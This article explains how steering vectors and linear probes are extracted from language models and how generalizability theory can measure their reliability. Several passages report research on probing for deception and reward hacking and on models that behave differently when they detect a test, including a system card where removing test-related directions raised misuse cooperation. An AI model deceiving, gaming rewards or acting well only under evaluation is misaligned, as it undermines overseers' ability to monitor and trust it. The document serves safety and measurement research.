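# Measuring the reliability of steering vectors and linear probes with generalizability theory

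## How steering vectors and linear probes are made and scored

Steering vectors and linear probes are tools for altering and examining the internal state of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Both use a direction, which is a list of numbers that researchers take to represent a concept inside the model, such as deception or refusal. Researchers use a linear probe's direction to estimate how strongly the concept is present while the model processes a text. They add a steering vector to the model's internal state to push its output towards the concept, or subtract it to push the output away. "Concept direction" means the direction in either role.

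*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) gives two reasons for looking inside a model. The main one is that a model's written-out reasoning does not always match the computation behind its answer. The other is that a probe costs a small fraction of what a second model acting as a monitor would.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

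A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a vector, which is a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta). The vector passes through a series of layers, 32 in that model. Each layer uses the token's current vector and those of earlier tokens to compute a correction, then adds it to the current vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is an activation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes the smallest part that adds to this total as a single neuron, which contributes one fixed vector multiplied by how active the neuron is. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final token into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A higher logit means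 a higher probability.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that activations are opaque to people as raw numbers. They are easier to work with geometrically. A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the points for texts that share a trait often lie to one side of the points for texts that lack it. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that high-level concepts generally correspond to directions in this space, and it is still disputed. Extracting a direction requires only the weaker assumption that one direction works well enough to be useful for a particular concept, model and layer.

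### One extraction, step by step

Bajwa and Poesio built directions for three behaviours in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. Their deception direction is the easiest to follow.

The first step was to make a contrast pair from each of 306 true facts. A pair is two conversations that differ only in the opening instruction, which describes the assistant as honest in one and deceptive in the other. The user asks for a fact and the assistant starts to state it ("The planet Pluto was reclassified as"). The statement stops five words before its end, so it could still turn out true or false. Both conversations share the topic, the grammar and the chat format, so subtracting the model's activations on one from those on the other removes what these contribute and leaves whatever the instruction changed.

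Other contrasts use multiple-choice questions or stories. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, appended an answer letter to multiple-choice questions. They randomised whether A or B stood for the behaviour, because otherwise the extracted direction might have represented the letter instead. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, had language models write matched stories about a concept and its opposite, for 1,036 such pairs.

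Next, the researcher runs the model on every text and saves the activations at chosen tokens. For deception, Bajwa and Poesio kept only the tokens of the unfinished fact, 7 out of 56 in the Pluto example, because the instruction contains the word "deceptive" and a probe could succeed just by detecting that word. Tan and colleagues kept only the activations at the answer letter. Scherbakov and colleagues averaged the activations over each story, leaving out its first 50 tokens.

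The direction is then the difference of means. With N pairs, and with h⁺ᵢ and h⁻ᵢ for the activations of the positive and negative member of pair i at some layer:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ)

This equals the average positive activation minus the average negative activation, so the formula also works on unpaired examples. Without pairing, the unwanted differences may not cancel.

Every layer yields its own v, so researchers have to choose which layer to use. Tan and colleagues tried all layers on validation data and chose layer 13 for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and layer 21 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Bajwa and Poesio chose layers separately for detection and steering. For deception, they used layer 12 to detect it and layers 11 to 15 to steer it. For awareness that a conversation has high stakes, the best detection layer was 20 and the best steering block was layers 6 to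 10. So a model may have no single "high-stakes direction", even when the data and the recipe are held fixed. The layer is also only one of several choices researchers make when extracting a vector.

### Classifiers and principal components

Logistic regression is the usual alternative for probes. It fits weights w and an offset b so that 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)) is near 1 for positive examples and near 0 for negative ones. The weights w are used as the direction. Because the fit optimizes only for separating the two classes, w can point well away from the line between their averages if that separates them better.

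A third option is the first principal component of the pair differences, the direction along which they vary most. This can fail badly even in the ideal case, considered by Im and Li (2025) in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, where every pair differs by exactly the same vector. The mean difference recovers that vector perfectly, but the principal component does not exist because identical differences have no variance. Im and Li also prove that the mean difference is the v that minimises the average of ‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖², the squared distance between a shifted negative activation and its positive partner, which follows from setting the derivative with respect to v to zero. The theorem covers activations only, but in their tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, the mean difference was mostly better at steering behaviour too. On refusal questions, steering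 with it gave 90% accuracy, compared with 80% for a classifier's weights and 64% for the principal component.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose that activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and that a researcher had three contrast pairs.

| Pair | Positive | Negative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 5) | (0, 1) | (3, 4) |
| 2 | (5, 1) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) |
| 3 | (7, −3) | (4, 1) | (3, −4) |

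The difference of means is v = (3, 0).

Reading means projecting an activation onto the direction v, which is done by multiplying matching coordinates, adding the products, and dividing by the length of v. Here the projection is the first coordinate, so the positives score 3, 5 and 7 and the negatives 0, 2 and 4. These scores can be graded by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. The positive scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 3 against 4), so AUROC is 0.89. Accuracy for the same direction and data also depends on a threshold. With a threshold of 3.5, halfway between the two averages, one positive falls below it and one negative above, so accuracy is four out of six, or 67%.

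The differences vary only in their second coordinate, so their first principal component is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to v. This component's AUROC is exactly 0.5, counting ties as half.

Logistic regression with no penalty on large weights converges to the direction (2, 1). Before this vector is divided by its length, all three positives score 11 and the negatives score 1, 5 and 9, so the two classes are perfectly separated.

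Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates divided by the product of the two lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. For (3, 0) and (2, 1) it is 6/(3 × √5) ≈ 0.89, an angle of about 27 degrees. In thousands of dimensions, unlike in two, directions drawn at random have a cosine very close to 0, so a cosine of 0.4 shows real overlap even though the angle is about 66 degrees.

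Steering means adding a multiple of the direction. Adding v once to the negative (2, 1) gives its positive partner, (5, 1). Adding it to (0, 1) gives (3, 1), whereas the partner is (3, 5). But the average of the shifted negatives equals the average of the positives, which no multiple of the classifier's (2, 1) can achieve. In this toy case, the classifier is better for reading and the mean difference is better for steering. Bajwa and Poesio found the same pattern for deception and high-stakes awareness, but the reverse for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They suspect that the layout of their sycophancy examples partly explains the reversal.

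### Scores on real models

AUROC depends only on the ordering of scores, so it is convenient for comparing probes whose scales differ. It is a poor guide to how well a probe would work as an alarm. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification on transcripts of AI agents working with tools and found an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the falsified transcripts when the threshold was set to allow 2% false alarms, and 18.9% when it was set to allow 1%.

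Steering a real model changes h to h + λv, where λ is the steering strength. Tan and colleagues varied λ from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the logit difference, which is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. A difference of 0 means that the model assigns the two answers equal probability, and a difference of 2 means odds of about 7 to 1 in favour of the answer that shows the behaviour. They fitted a straight line to the average difference across strengths and called its slope steerability. A negative slope means that the vector steers the model away from the behaviour, which happened for some inputs.

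Steering strength has no common unit, so the same number in two papers can mean very different changes to the activations. Bajwa and Poesio define a strength of 1 as the distance from the average negative activation to the average positive one. Scherbakov and colleagues rescale v to a fraction of the typical activation length at its layer and try fractions of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5.

Multiple-choice answers capture little of a model's behaviour, so many studies have a second language model grade freely written text. Bajwa and Poesio had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate each reply from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and again for coherence. They did not check the grader against human raters. They also asked the steered model whether a transcript showed the behaviour, yes or no, and scaled the shift in its answer so that 1 meant the full gap between negative and positive transcripts. The two measures often disagreed.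 On real conversations, steering towards high stakes at strength 2 moved the yes-or-no answer by 1.34, while the grader's rating of the replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. For sycophancy at strength 1, the yes-or-no answer moved 0.53 in the wrong direction, yet the grader gave the replies 9.71 out of 10. That sycophancy score is hard to trust, because the grader gave the same replies only 2.88 for coherence.

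### What safety researchers use them for

Much of the work concerns lying and cheating. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. Their best probes were more than 90% accurate, but probes on models with 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model earns its score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task.

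Evaluation awareness is a problem for safety tests, which lose their value if a model behaves well only when its input looks like a test. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, a 2026 ICLR paper, trains a model to write code one way under evaluation and another way in deployment, then uses a steering vector to bring out the deployment behaviour during a test. Anthropic tried both probing and steering in the system card (a published safety assessment) for its Claude Mythos Preview model. It built a probe from prompts that announce a test and matched prompts that do not, and found the probe "somewhat noisy". On an earlier version of the model, it also subtracted three directions related to testing and monitoring. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mostly as cooperation with human misuse. How much this result shows about the model's behaviour outside tests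 depends on how reliable those directions are.

### Reliability and validity

Such a direction can be unreliable, invalid, or both. It is reliable if another team following the same recipe with different but equally reasonable examples or wording would get the same result. It is valid if it corresponds to the intended concept rather than to something that happened to accompany that concept in the examples.

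Scherbakov and colleagues split their 1,000 stories per side into halves and extracted a direction from each half. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.994 to 0.995, which is excellent reliability with respect to the choice of stories. This result doesn't establish whether the "honesty" direction represents honesty or how language models write honest characters, so the researchers also searched real chats and web pages for examples.

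The sycophancy probe of Bajwa and Poesio shows how a probe's scores can be reproducible without being valid. A sycophantic reply repeats the user's false claim, but an honest reply to a correct user also repeats the user's claim. A probe that detected only this repetition would score fairly well on their data and on any new data of the same design. Genuine agreements made up 29% of the negative training examples, which works against that shortcut, but Bajwa and Poesio did not test whether the probe relied on it.

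In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt designed it to do this, so it isn't evidence that ordinary steering vectors behave this way. Still, the vector is fixed and works every time, even though it can't be named after any single concept.

Evaluation-awareness probes have both problems. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) kept the task text fixed and changed only the wording that announced a test, and the score changed with it. He also found that surface features of the text largely separate the test items from the ordinary ones, so a direction with no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores.

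## How generalizability theory separates sources of measurement error

A measurement can be stable under one kind of change, such as a new set of stories, but unstable under another, such as a new wording. Educational testers have the same problem, because a student's exam mark may depend on the questions, the examiner and the day. They use generalizability theory to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each source.

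### One true score and one error

The older approach, classical test theory, starts from a single equation:

X = T + E

The observed score X is the sum of the true score T and the error E. The true score is what a person's average would be over endless independent repetitions of the test. Errors average zero and are uncorrelated with true scores, so Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E). Reliability is the share of the observed variance that comes from true scores, Var(T)/Var(X).

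We can't observe T, but we can estimate reliability from scores on two parallel tests. Parallel tests have the same true score for each person and the same error variance, and their errors are unrelated. The two scores share only T, so their covariance is Var(T) and their correlation is Var(T)/Var(X), which is the reliability.

For test-retest reliability, testers give the same test twice and correlate the results. For split-half reliability, they give it once, score two halves separately and correlate those. A split-half correlation describes a test of half the length, so it understates the reliability of the whole. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. Averaging k parallel measurements leaves the true-score variance alone and divides the error variance by k, so if one measurement has reliability ρ, the average of k has reliability

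ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If the two halves of a test correlate at 0.6, the full test has a reliability of 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. Reaching 0.9 would take six such halves, or a test three times as long.

### More questions or more graders?

The k in this formula counts repetitions of the whole measurement, but most measurements have several parts that researchers could repeat separately. Suppose they rank language models by having each model answer one question and one grader score the answer, and the ranking has a reliability of 0.5. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts 0.67 for twice as much measurement, but it doesn't determine whether to double the questions or the graders. If all the error comes from models being better at some questions than at others, a second question raises reliability to 0.67 and a second grader has no effect. The reverse is true if all the error comes from graders favouring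 different models. The initial reliability is 0.5 in both cases, so researchers can't use it to decide which part to repeat.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI systems, simulates repeated runs of a benchmark in which the prompts, the models' random sampling and the raters all vary. In the simulation, rater disagreement is the largest source of variation that the evaluator could fix, and adding questions would not fix it.

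A single error term also does not specify what counts as error. When students retake the same questions, any luck they had with those particular questions repeats, so it counts as part of the true score. If the second test has new questions, the same luck counts as error. Internal consistency, the agreement among questions within one sitting, treats a student's good or bad day as part of the true score. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a training module from the National Council on Measurement in Education, explains that reliability is almost always lowest for new questions on a new day and highest for internal consistency. A test developer could therefore report higher reliability by switching coefficients, without improving the test.

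### Facets and universes

Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser published the first article on generalizability theory in 1963. In *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (2003) describes the 1972 book by Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam as the defining treatment of the theory.

Generalizability theory treats an observed score as one of many that the investigator would have accepted. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965), in *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance*, illustrate this with a person's weight. Nurse Thompson might take the reading at 11 a.m. on the machine in Dr King's office, but another time, machine or observer would have been just as good. Time, machine and observer are facets, and each particular time, machine or observer is a level of its facet. All the readings that the investigator would accept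 make up the universe of admissible observations. The person is the object of measurement, not a facet.

The universe of generalization is the set of all readings that the investigator wants to draw a conclusion about, and a person's universe score is their average over that set. The universe score replaces the true score, but it depends on the purpose of the measurement. For example, someone studying how weight changes from hour to hour would average over machines and observers but not over times. Gleser and colleagues therefore hold that an instrument has many reliabilities, one for each combination of intended conclusion and study design.

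A facet is random if the levels in the study are a sample from a larger set, and fixed if the conclusion concerns only those levels. Huebner, Skar and Huang, in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory* (2025), discuss a facet that could be treated as either. Two raters scored 419 texts by Norwegian schoolchildren on eight scales, including vocabulary, spelling and organization. If the conclusion concerns writing as native-language teachers judge it, and these eight scales cover what those teachers look for, the facet is fixed. If it concerns writing in general, which second-language teachers might judge with more attention to grammar, the facet is random. Researchers can't determine from the data which treatment is right. Treating the facet as fixed gives a higher reliability because it narrows the conclusion.

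Designs also differ in how they combine facets. In a crossed design, every rater scores every text, while in a nested design, each text has its own raters. When a text in a nested design gets a low score, the investigator can't tell whether its raters were strict in general or disliked that text in particular. A G-study collects data to estimate the size of each source of variance, and it works best when fully crossed because each source then has a separate estimate. A D-study uses those estimates to calculate how reliable a proposed design would be, whether crossed or nested.

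Even a large study can't estimate the effect of a facet with only one level. NCME calls this "the problem of one" and warns that reliability figures from such a study are biased. A probe built with a single prompt template has this problem, no matter how many examples fill the template.

### The linear model

Take a crossed design with one facet. Let p be the object of measurement (the letter comes from "person", but p can equally be a language model) and let i be a level of the facet, such as a prompt. Then

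Xₚᵢ = μ + νₚ + νᵢ + νₚᵢ

Here μ is the overall mean. The effect νₚ is p's universe score minus μ, and νᵢ is the average score at level i minus μ, so an easy prompt has a positive νᵢ. The residual νₚᵢ is whatever remains. It includes both random error and the interaction, such as one model doing unusually well with one prompt. Separating the two would require repeated scores for the same model and prompt.

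The effects are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

σ²(X) = σ²(p) + σ²(i) + σ²(pi)

Each term on the right is a variance component. Brennan points out that the model doesn't require normally distributed effects. X is a single number here, but the same decomposition can be applied to each coordinate of a direction.

With two crossed facets, such as tasks t and raters r, the model is

Xₚₜᵣ = μ + νₚ + νₜ + νᵣ + νₚₜ + νₚᵣ + νₜᵣ + νₚₜᵣ

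and there are seven components. σ²(t) is large if tasks differ in difficulty, and σ²(r) is large if raters differ in strictness. A large σ²(pt) means that different people do well on different tasks, and a large σ²(pr) means that raters favour different people. σ²(tr) measures whether raters disagree about which tasks people did well on overall. σ²(ptr) again contains everything left over.

### Rankings and absolute levels

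A difficult prompt that lowers every model's score by three points leaves their ranking unchanged, but it could push a model below a pass mark. Generalizability theory therefore distinguishes two kinds of error. Relative error, δ, includes only the interactions that involve p, because only these can change the ranking. Absolute error, Δ, includes every component except σ²(p).

Averaging over more levels of a facet shrinks the components that involve it. For an average over n levels of one facet,

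σ²(δ) = σ²(pi)/n

σ²(Δ) = σ²(i)/n + σ²(pi)/n

The generalizability coefficient and the dependability index are then

Eρ² = σ²(p) / (σ²(p) + σ²(δ))

Φ = σ²(p) / (σ²(p) + σ²(Δ))

Φ is never higher than Eρ², and the two are equal only if all levels are equally difficult. The names vary between sources. For example, Stanford AIMS Lab uses "generalizability coefficient" for a formula that counts item difficulty as error, which is Φ in the notation here, so a reader comparing two studies should check their formulas.

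With two facets, each component shrinks in proportion to the number of levels of every facet it involves:

σ²(δ) = σ²(pt)/nₜ + σ²(pr)/nᵣ + σ²(ptr)/(nₜnᵣ)

Absolute error variance is relative error variance plus σ²(t)/nₜ + σ²(r)/nᵣ + σ²(tr)/(nₜnᵣ). Unlike the Spearman–Brown formula, both formulas let nₜ and nᵣ vary separately. Measuring more people or models improves the estimates of the variance components, but it doesn't make any one model's score more reliable, because the number measured doesn't appear in either formula.

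### A worked example

Suppose that three models each receive a score under two prompts.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Model B | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Model C | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Mean | 6.67 | 8.67 | 7.67 |

Model A scores higher than model B under prompt 1 and lower under prompt 2. If the pass mark were 8, model B would pass only under prompt 2.

Estimating the components usually starts with mean squares, which measure how much the scores vary between models, between prompts and in the residual.

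The squared distances of the three model means from 7.67 are 2.78, 0.44 and 5.44, which add up to 8.67. Multiplying this sum by the number of prompts (2) gives 17.33, and dividing that by the degrees of freedom (the number of models minus one, which is 2) gives a mean square of 8.67.

Each prompt's mean differs from 7.67 by 1, so the squared differences add up to 2. Multiplying by 3, the number of models, and dividing by one degree of freedom gives a mean square of 6.

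The residual for each score is the score minus its model's mean, minus its prompt's mean, plus the overall mean. The residuals are 1 and −1 for model A, −1 and 1 for model B, and 0 and 0 for model C. Their squares add up to 4, and there are (3 − 1)(2 − 1) = 2 degrees of freedom, so the residual mean square is 4/2 = 2.

These mean squares aren't yet the components. The models' means would differ somewhat even if all the models had the same universe score, because each mean includes the residuals for just two prompts. On average over many studies with nₚ models and nᵢ prompts, the mean squares equal

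- models: σ²(pi) + nᵢσ²(p)
- prompts: σ²(pi) + nₚσ²(i)
- residual: σ²(pi)

Putting the observed values on the left-hand side of these equations and solving gives σ²(pi) = 2, σ²(p) = (8.67 − 2)/2 = 3.33 and σ²(i) = (6 − 2)/3 = 1.33.

For a single prompt, Eρ² = 3.33/(3.33 + 2) = 0.625 and Φ = 3.33/(3.33 + 1.33 + 2) = 0.50. For an average over two prompts, the error components halve, so Eρ² = 3.33/(3.33 + 1) = 0.77 and Φ = 3.33/(3.33 + 0.67 + 1) = 0.67. The Spearman–Brown formula must give the same Eρ², 2 × 0.625/1.625 = 0.77, because the design has only one facet to average over.

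By the same arithmetic, a study would need six prompts to reach an Eρ² of 0.9 and nine to reach a Φ of 0.9. The same increase in Eρ² takes proportionally more items when Eρ² is already high. Brennan calculates that raising it from 0.50 to 0.55 takes 22% more items, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 takes 111% more. The estimated components are very uncertain, however, because they come from only three models and two prompts.

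### The intraclass correlation

Many papers report reliability as an intraclass correlation, the share of variance that lies between the objects of measurement. One common version, for consistency, ignores differences in average level between prompts and equals Eρ² for one prompt (0.625 in the example). The other, for absolute agreement, counts those differences as error and equals Φ (0.50).

The ordinary correlation between the two columns of scores is slightly different, at 0.64. The covariance between the columns is 3.33, which equals the estimated model component. The ordinary correlation divides this by the geometric mean of the two columns' variances (4.33 and 6.33), while the intraclass correlation divides it by their arithmetic mean. Like Eρ², the ordinary correlation is unaffected by a uniform shift. If every model had scored exactly two points higher on prompt 2 than on prompt 1,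 both would be 1, but Φ would be below 1.

Brennan shows that, for an average over several prompts, Eρ² is the consistency version stepped up with the Spearman–Brown formula. In a one-facet crossed design, its estimate is identical to Cronbach's alpha, the measure of internal consistency routinely reported in questionnaire studies. Computing alpha is therefore equivalent to running a small G-study with items as the only facet.

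### Restricted maximum likelihood

The mean-square method is simplest when the table is complete. If some scores are missing, or some prompts have more examples than others, researchers usually use restricted maximum likelihood (REML). They assume that the effects are normally distributed, so they can calculate how probable the observed scores would be for any set of variance components. A computer then searches for the set that makes the scores most probable.

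Ordinary maximum likelihood tends to underestimate variance because it treats the estimated overall mean as if it were the true one. REML corrects this by using only differences among the scores, which don't depend on the overall mean. The word "restricted" refers to this correction. The usual formula for a sample variance corrects the same problem by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. NCME demonstrates REML with `lmer`, a function in the statistical language R. For a complete table like the one above, REML gives the same components as the mean squares do, as long as none of them is negative.

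### Negative estimates

An estimated variance component can be negative, even though a true variance can't, because it is calculated by subtraction. This happens if we drop model C from the example. The remaining scores are (6, 6) and (5, 9). The mean square for models falls to 1 and the residual mean square rises to 4, so the estimated model component is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. The estimate is negative because the two prompts rank the models in opposite orders. These four scores give no evidence that one model is better in general, but they are far too few to show that the models are equal.

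Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, give two possible causes of negative variance estimates: chance in a small sample, or a linear model that doesn't fit the data. The usual remedy, which Cronbach and his co-authors suggested, is to replace the negative value with zero and use the zero in any later calculation. This is reasonable but introduces a bias, because it removes errors in only one direction. REML programs such as `lmer` keep every component at zero or above during estimation, which may change the other components. Shavelson and Webb favour Bayesian methods, which rule out negative values and give a range of plausible values for each component.

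In real data analyzed by Gleser and colleagues, two psychiatrists rated 12 patients on six symptoms of anxiety. The estimated variance component for differences in strictness between the psychiatrists was −0.014. This negative estimate is small compared with the patient component of 0.419, so it is harmless and probably means the two psychiatrists were about equally strict.

The reliability of the same ratings depends on whether symptoms are treated as a fixed or random facet. The patient-by-symptom variance component was 0.427, so patients differed as much in which symptoms they had as in how anxious they were overall. With scores averaged over six symptoms and two psychiatrists, the reliability was 0.66 when both facets were random. Treating the six symptoms as fixed raised it to 0.77, because the patient-by-symptom variance then counted towards the universe score instead of error.

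### A science test in California

*Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2000) reanalyses a larger example, a voluntary science assessment in California in 1989–90. Students rotated through five stations, spending about 15 minutes at each. They had to find out which materials conduct electricity, classify leaves, identify a rock, measure properties of water and work out why the fish in a lake were dying. Three raters scored every student's written answers on every task from 0 to 4, so the design was fully crossed.

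| Source | Variance component | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Persons | 0.298 | 29% |
| Tasks | 0.092 | 9% |
| Raters | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| Persons × tasks | 0.493 | 48% |
| Persons × raters | 0.000 | 0% |
| Tasks × raters | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| Residual | 0.148 | 14% |

The largest component by far is persons × tasks. Compared with other students, a student who did well with rocks often did badly with leaves. The raters contributed very little variance, which Brennan attributes to clear scoring rules and good training.

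The original design of five tasks and three raters gives Eρ² = 0.73 and Φ = 0.70. Ten tasks with one rater give 0.82 and 0.80, even though each student gets 10 ratings instead of 15. With five tasks, adding raters could not raise Eρ² above 0.75, because an error variance of 0.493/5 would remain. But ten tasks would burden schools because they take twice as long to run.

Agreement between raters alone would greatly overstate the reliability of these scores. If two raters score the same students on the same task, the correlation between their scores is about (0.298 + 0.493)/(0.298 + 0.493 + 0.148) = 0.84, but Eρ² for one task and one rater is 0.298/0.939 = 0.32. The correlation is higher because the single task is a hidden fixed facet, so the correlation includes students' knack for that task along with their general ability in science.

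Students did each task only once, so occasion is another hidden facet. Brennan cites three studies that repeated similar science tests on a second occasion and found that students' relative standing on a single task changed considerably, while their standing over all tasks changed little. Some of the 0.493 may therefore reflect day-to-day changes in performance rather than lasting differences in what each student is good at. Adding tasks would reduce the error in either case.

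A coefficient also depends on how much the people in the sample differ. Eρ² would fall if the students were more alike, even if the errors stayed the same, so Brennan advises also reporting the variance components and the size of the error. In the original design, the standard error for a student's absolute level is 0.36 points. If the errors are normally distributed, about 95% of students' scores are off by no more than 0.7 points in either direction, which on a scale from 0 to 4 is enough to change many students' results. Similarly, Stanford AIMS Lab points out that an AI benchmark can have high overall reliability and still be useless for ranking the best models if those models get nearly every question right.

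Raters don't have such a small role in every field. Shavelson and Webb describe a study in which two interviewers each questioned 20 survivors of a disaster, and two raters then scored the interviews for anxiety. The survivor-by-interviewer component (1.82) was almost as large as the component for survivors themselves (1.84), while the survivor-by-rater component was 0.27. With one interviewer and one rater, Eρ² was 0.33. Based on these components, adding a second rater would raise it to 0.40, and adding a second interviewer instead would raise it to 0.48. The main problem was how the interviewers drew out information.

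Investigators can also easily make tasks agree by making them all slight variations of one another. The person-by-task component would shrink and Eρ² would rise, but the score would describe a narrower skill. Brennan advises against gaining reliability at the expense of validity in this way. The theory can't determine how wide the range of tasks should be, so investigators have to specify and defend it themselves.

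## Treating vector extraction as a measurement

To apply generalizability theory to a concept direction, researchers must first decide what the measurement should describe, which depends on the claim they want to make. The same activations can provide reliable evidence for one claim but almost none for another.

### The object depends on the claim

If a paper claims that model A is more deceptive than model B, the object of measurement is the model. Each model gets a score, and the examples and framings used to produce it are facets. Noël used this design to measure evaluation awareness, crossing four Qwen2.5 models with 36 pairs of framings and four blocks of items.

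If the claim is instead that a particular reply is deceptive, the object of measurement is the reply. The model is fixed, because the probe will only run on that model. The researcher needs the probe to rank replies in about the same order as a probe built from other examples would. A probe can do this even when it can't reliably rank models. For example, a probe with an AUROC between 0.95 and 0.96 in every model would sort replies well in each of them, but a little noise would change the ranking of the models.

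A paper might also claim to have found "the honesty direction" of a model. For this claim, the object of measurement is the concept, and the measurement is a whole vector. Other examples of honesty should give nearly the same vector, and examples of other concepts should give different ones.

The model can even be a facet. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models read transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons and rate seven aspects of the teaching, using several prompts. They defined the error of each rating as the squared difference between the rating and a measure of how much the teacher's pupils had learned. They wanted to find the errors that language models have in common, so they treated models and prompts as facets to average over. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only about 15% of the variation in the error. Differences this small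 suited their purpose, because a few models are enough to find the shared errors, but they would be too small for a study that tries to rank models.

### Random and fixed facets

A direction depends on many choices, and each is a candidate facet. The treatments below suit most claims about safety.

| Facet | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast examples | Random | Other examples of the same kind would have served equally well |
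| Wording of the wrapper | Random | Many wordings express the same framing |
| Layer | Fixed | Layers do different work, and a monitor reads from a particular one |
| Token positions and extraction formula | Fixed | Another team can copy them from the paper |
| Undocumented processing steps | Random | Another team has to guess them |
| Steering strength | Fixed | Its effect is systematic, and the user chooses it |
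| Random seed for generated text | Random | No seed is special |
| Grader | Either | A claim may concern one grader's ratings or the behaviour itself |

Wording matters most here, because researchers usually treat it as fixed without saying so. Fixing the wording supports conclusions only about one exact notice, such as "this session is a supervised trial", but researchers want to draw conclusions about evaluation awareness. Noël points out that "a prompt that announces an evaluation" describes a large family of prompts, and the method has no rule for choosing among them. He designed his own framings (six for evaluation and six for deployment) rather than sampling them from what researchers write, so the size of the wording effect he found depends partly on his selection. The evaluation framing and the deployment framing are separate facets, since a researcher can change either one and keep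 the other.

Examples may come in clusters. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) extracted sentiment directions from pairs of pleased and annoyed messages, with four pairs on each of 25 topics. Because pairs on the same topic have more in common than pairs on different topics, they kept all four pairs of a topic in the same half when they split the data. In generalizability theory, these pairs are nested in topics, and adding more pairs on the same topics would not reduce the topic error.

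Treating the layer as fixed is harder to justify if the researcher picked it by searching for the best result. Different examples might have led to a different layer, so a fair repetition has to include the search. The search also has to use separate data from the measurement, because a layer chosen for high agreement will look too good on the topics used to choose it. Said and colleagues therefore chose layers using ten topics and measured agreement on the other fifteen.

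Noël wrote 12 versions of one published pipeline, all consistent with its description, and treated the version as a facet. The versions differed in undocumented details, such as which line-break characters the prompt file used. A team that publishes its code can defend treating these details as fixed, but only for conclusions about that code.

### What a retest can mean

A student who takes a test twice may score differently because they were tired on one of the days. A language model's weights don't change between runs, so the same text produces the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences that depend on the hardware and software. Two runs on the same text would therefore give almost exactly the same direction, even if that direction were meaningless. Their agreement is a check on the computation, but it doesn't show whether different examples would produce a similar direction.

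A useful retest repeats the extraction with new levels of at least one random facet. The result depends on which facet changes. When Noël kept the framings and used separate halves of the items, the two directions had a cosine of 0.9995. Between directions from different pairs of framings, the cosine was 0.3749. Someone could report either number as the test-retest reliability of "the evaluation-awareness direction", so readers can't interpret a reliability figure without knowing which facet changed.

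A probe's score for a given model, wrapper and item is the same on every run, so the residual in its G-study contains only interaction, without the random error that is usually mixed in. One model might, for example, get an unusual score with one wrapper on one item. Adding wrappers or items can average this interaction out, but repeating the run can't.

In steering experiments where the model samples its replies at random, a second reply to the same prompt can differ from the first. Researchers can estimate the error from this sampling by generating several replies per prompt.

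### How well two estimated directions should agree

The reliability of a single score is the share of its variance that comes from the object. A similar ratio exists for a difference-of-means direction, even though it has thousands of coordinates.

Let dᵢ = h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ be the difference between the two activations of pair i. Suppose that the pairs are independent draws from a large set, that their average difference over the whole set is μ, and that Σ is the covariance matrix of the differences. The difference of means over n pairs is then

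v = μ + e

where e is an error that averages zero and has covariance Σ/n. The vector μ plays the part of the universe score, as the direction that unlimited pairs of this kind would give. The expected squared length of e is tr Σ/n, where the trace tr Σ is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates.

A second team uses n other pairs and gets v′ = μ + e′. The dot product of the two estimates is

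v·v′ = |μ|² + μ·e + μ·e′ + e·e′

The last three terms average zero because the errors average zero and are independent of each other, so the expected dot product is |μ|². The squared length of each estimate averages |μ|² + tr Σ/n, because it includes the squared length of the error, which averages tr Σ/n.

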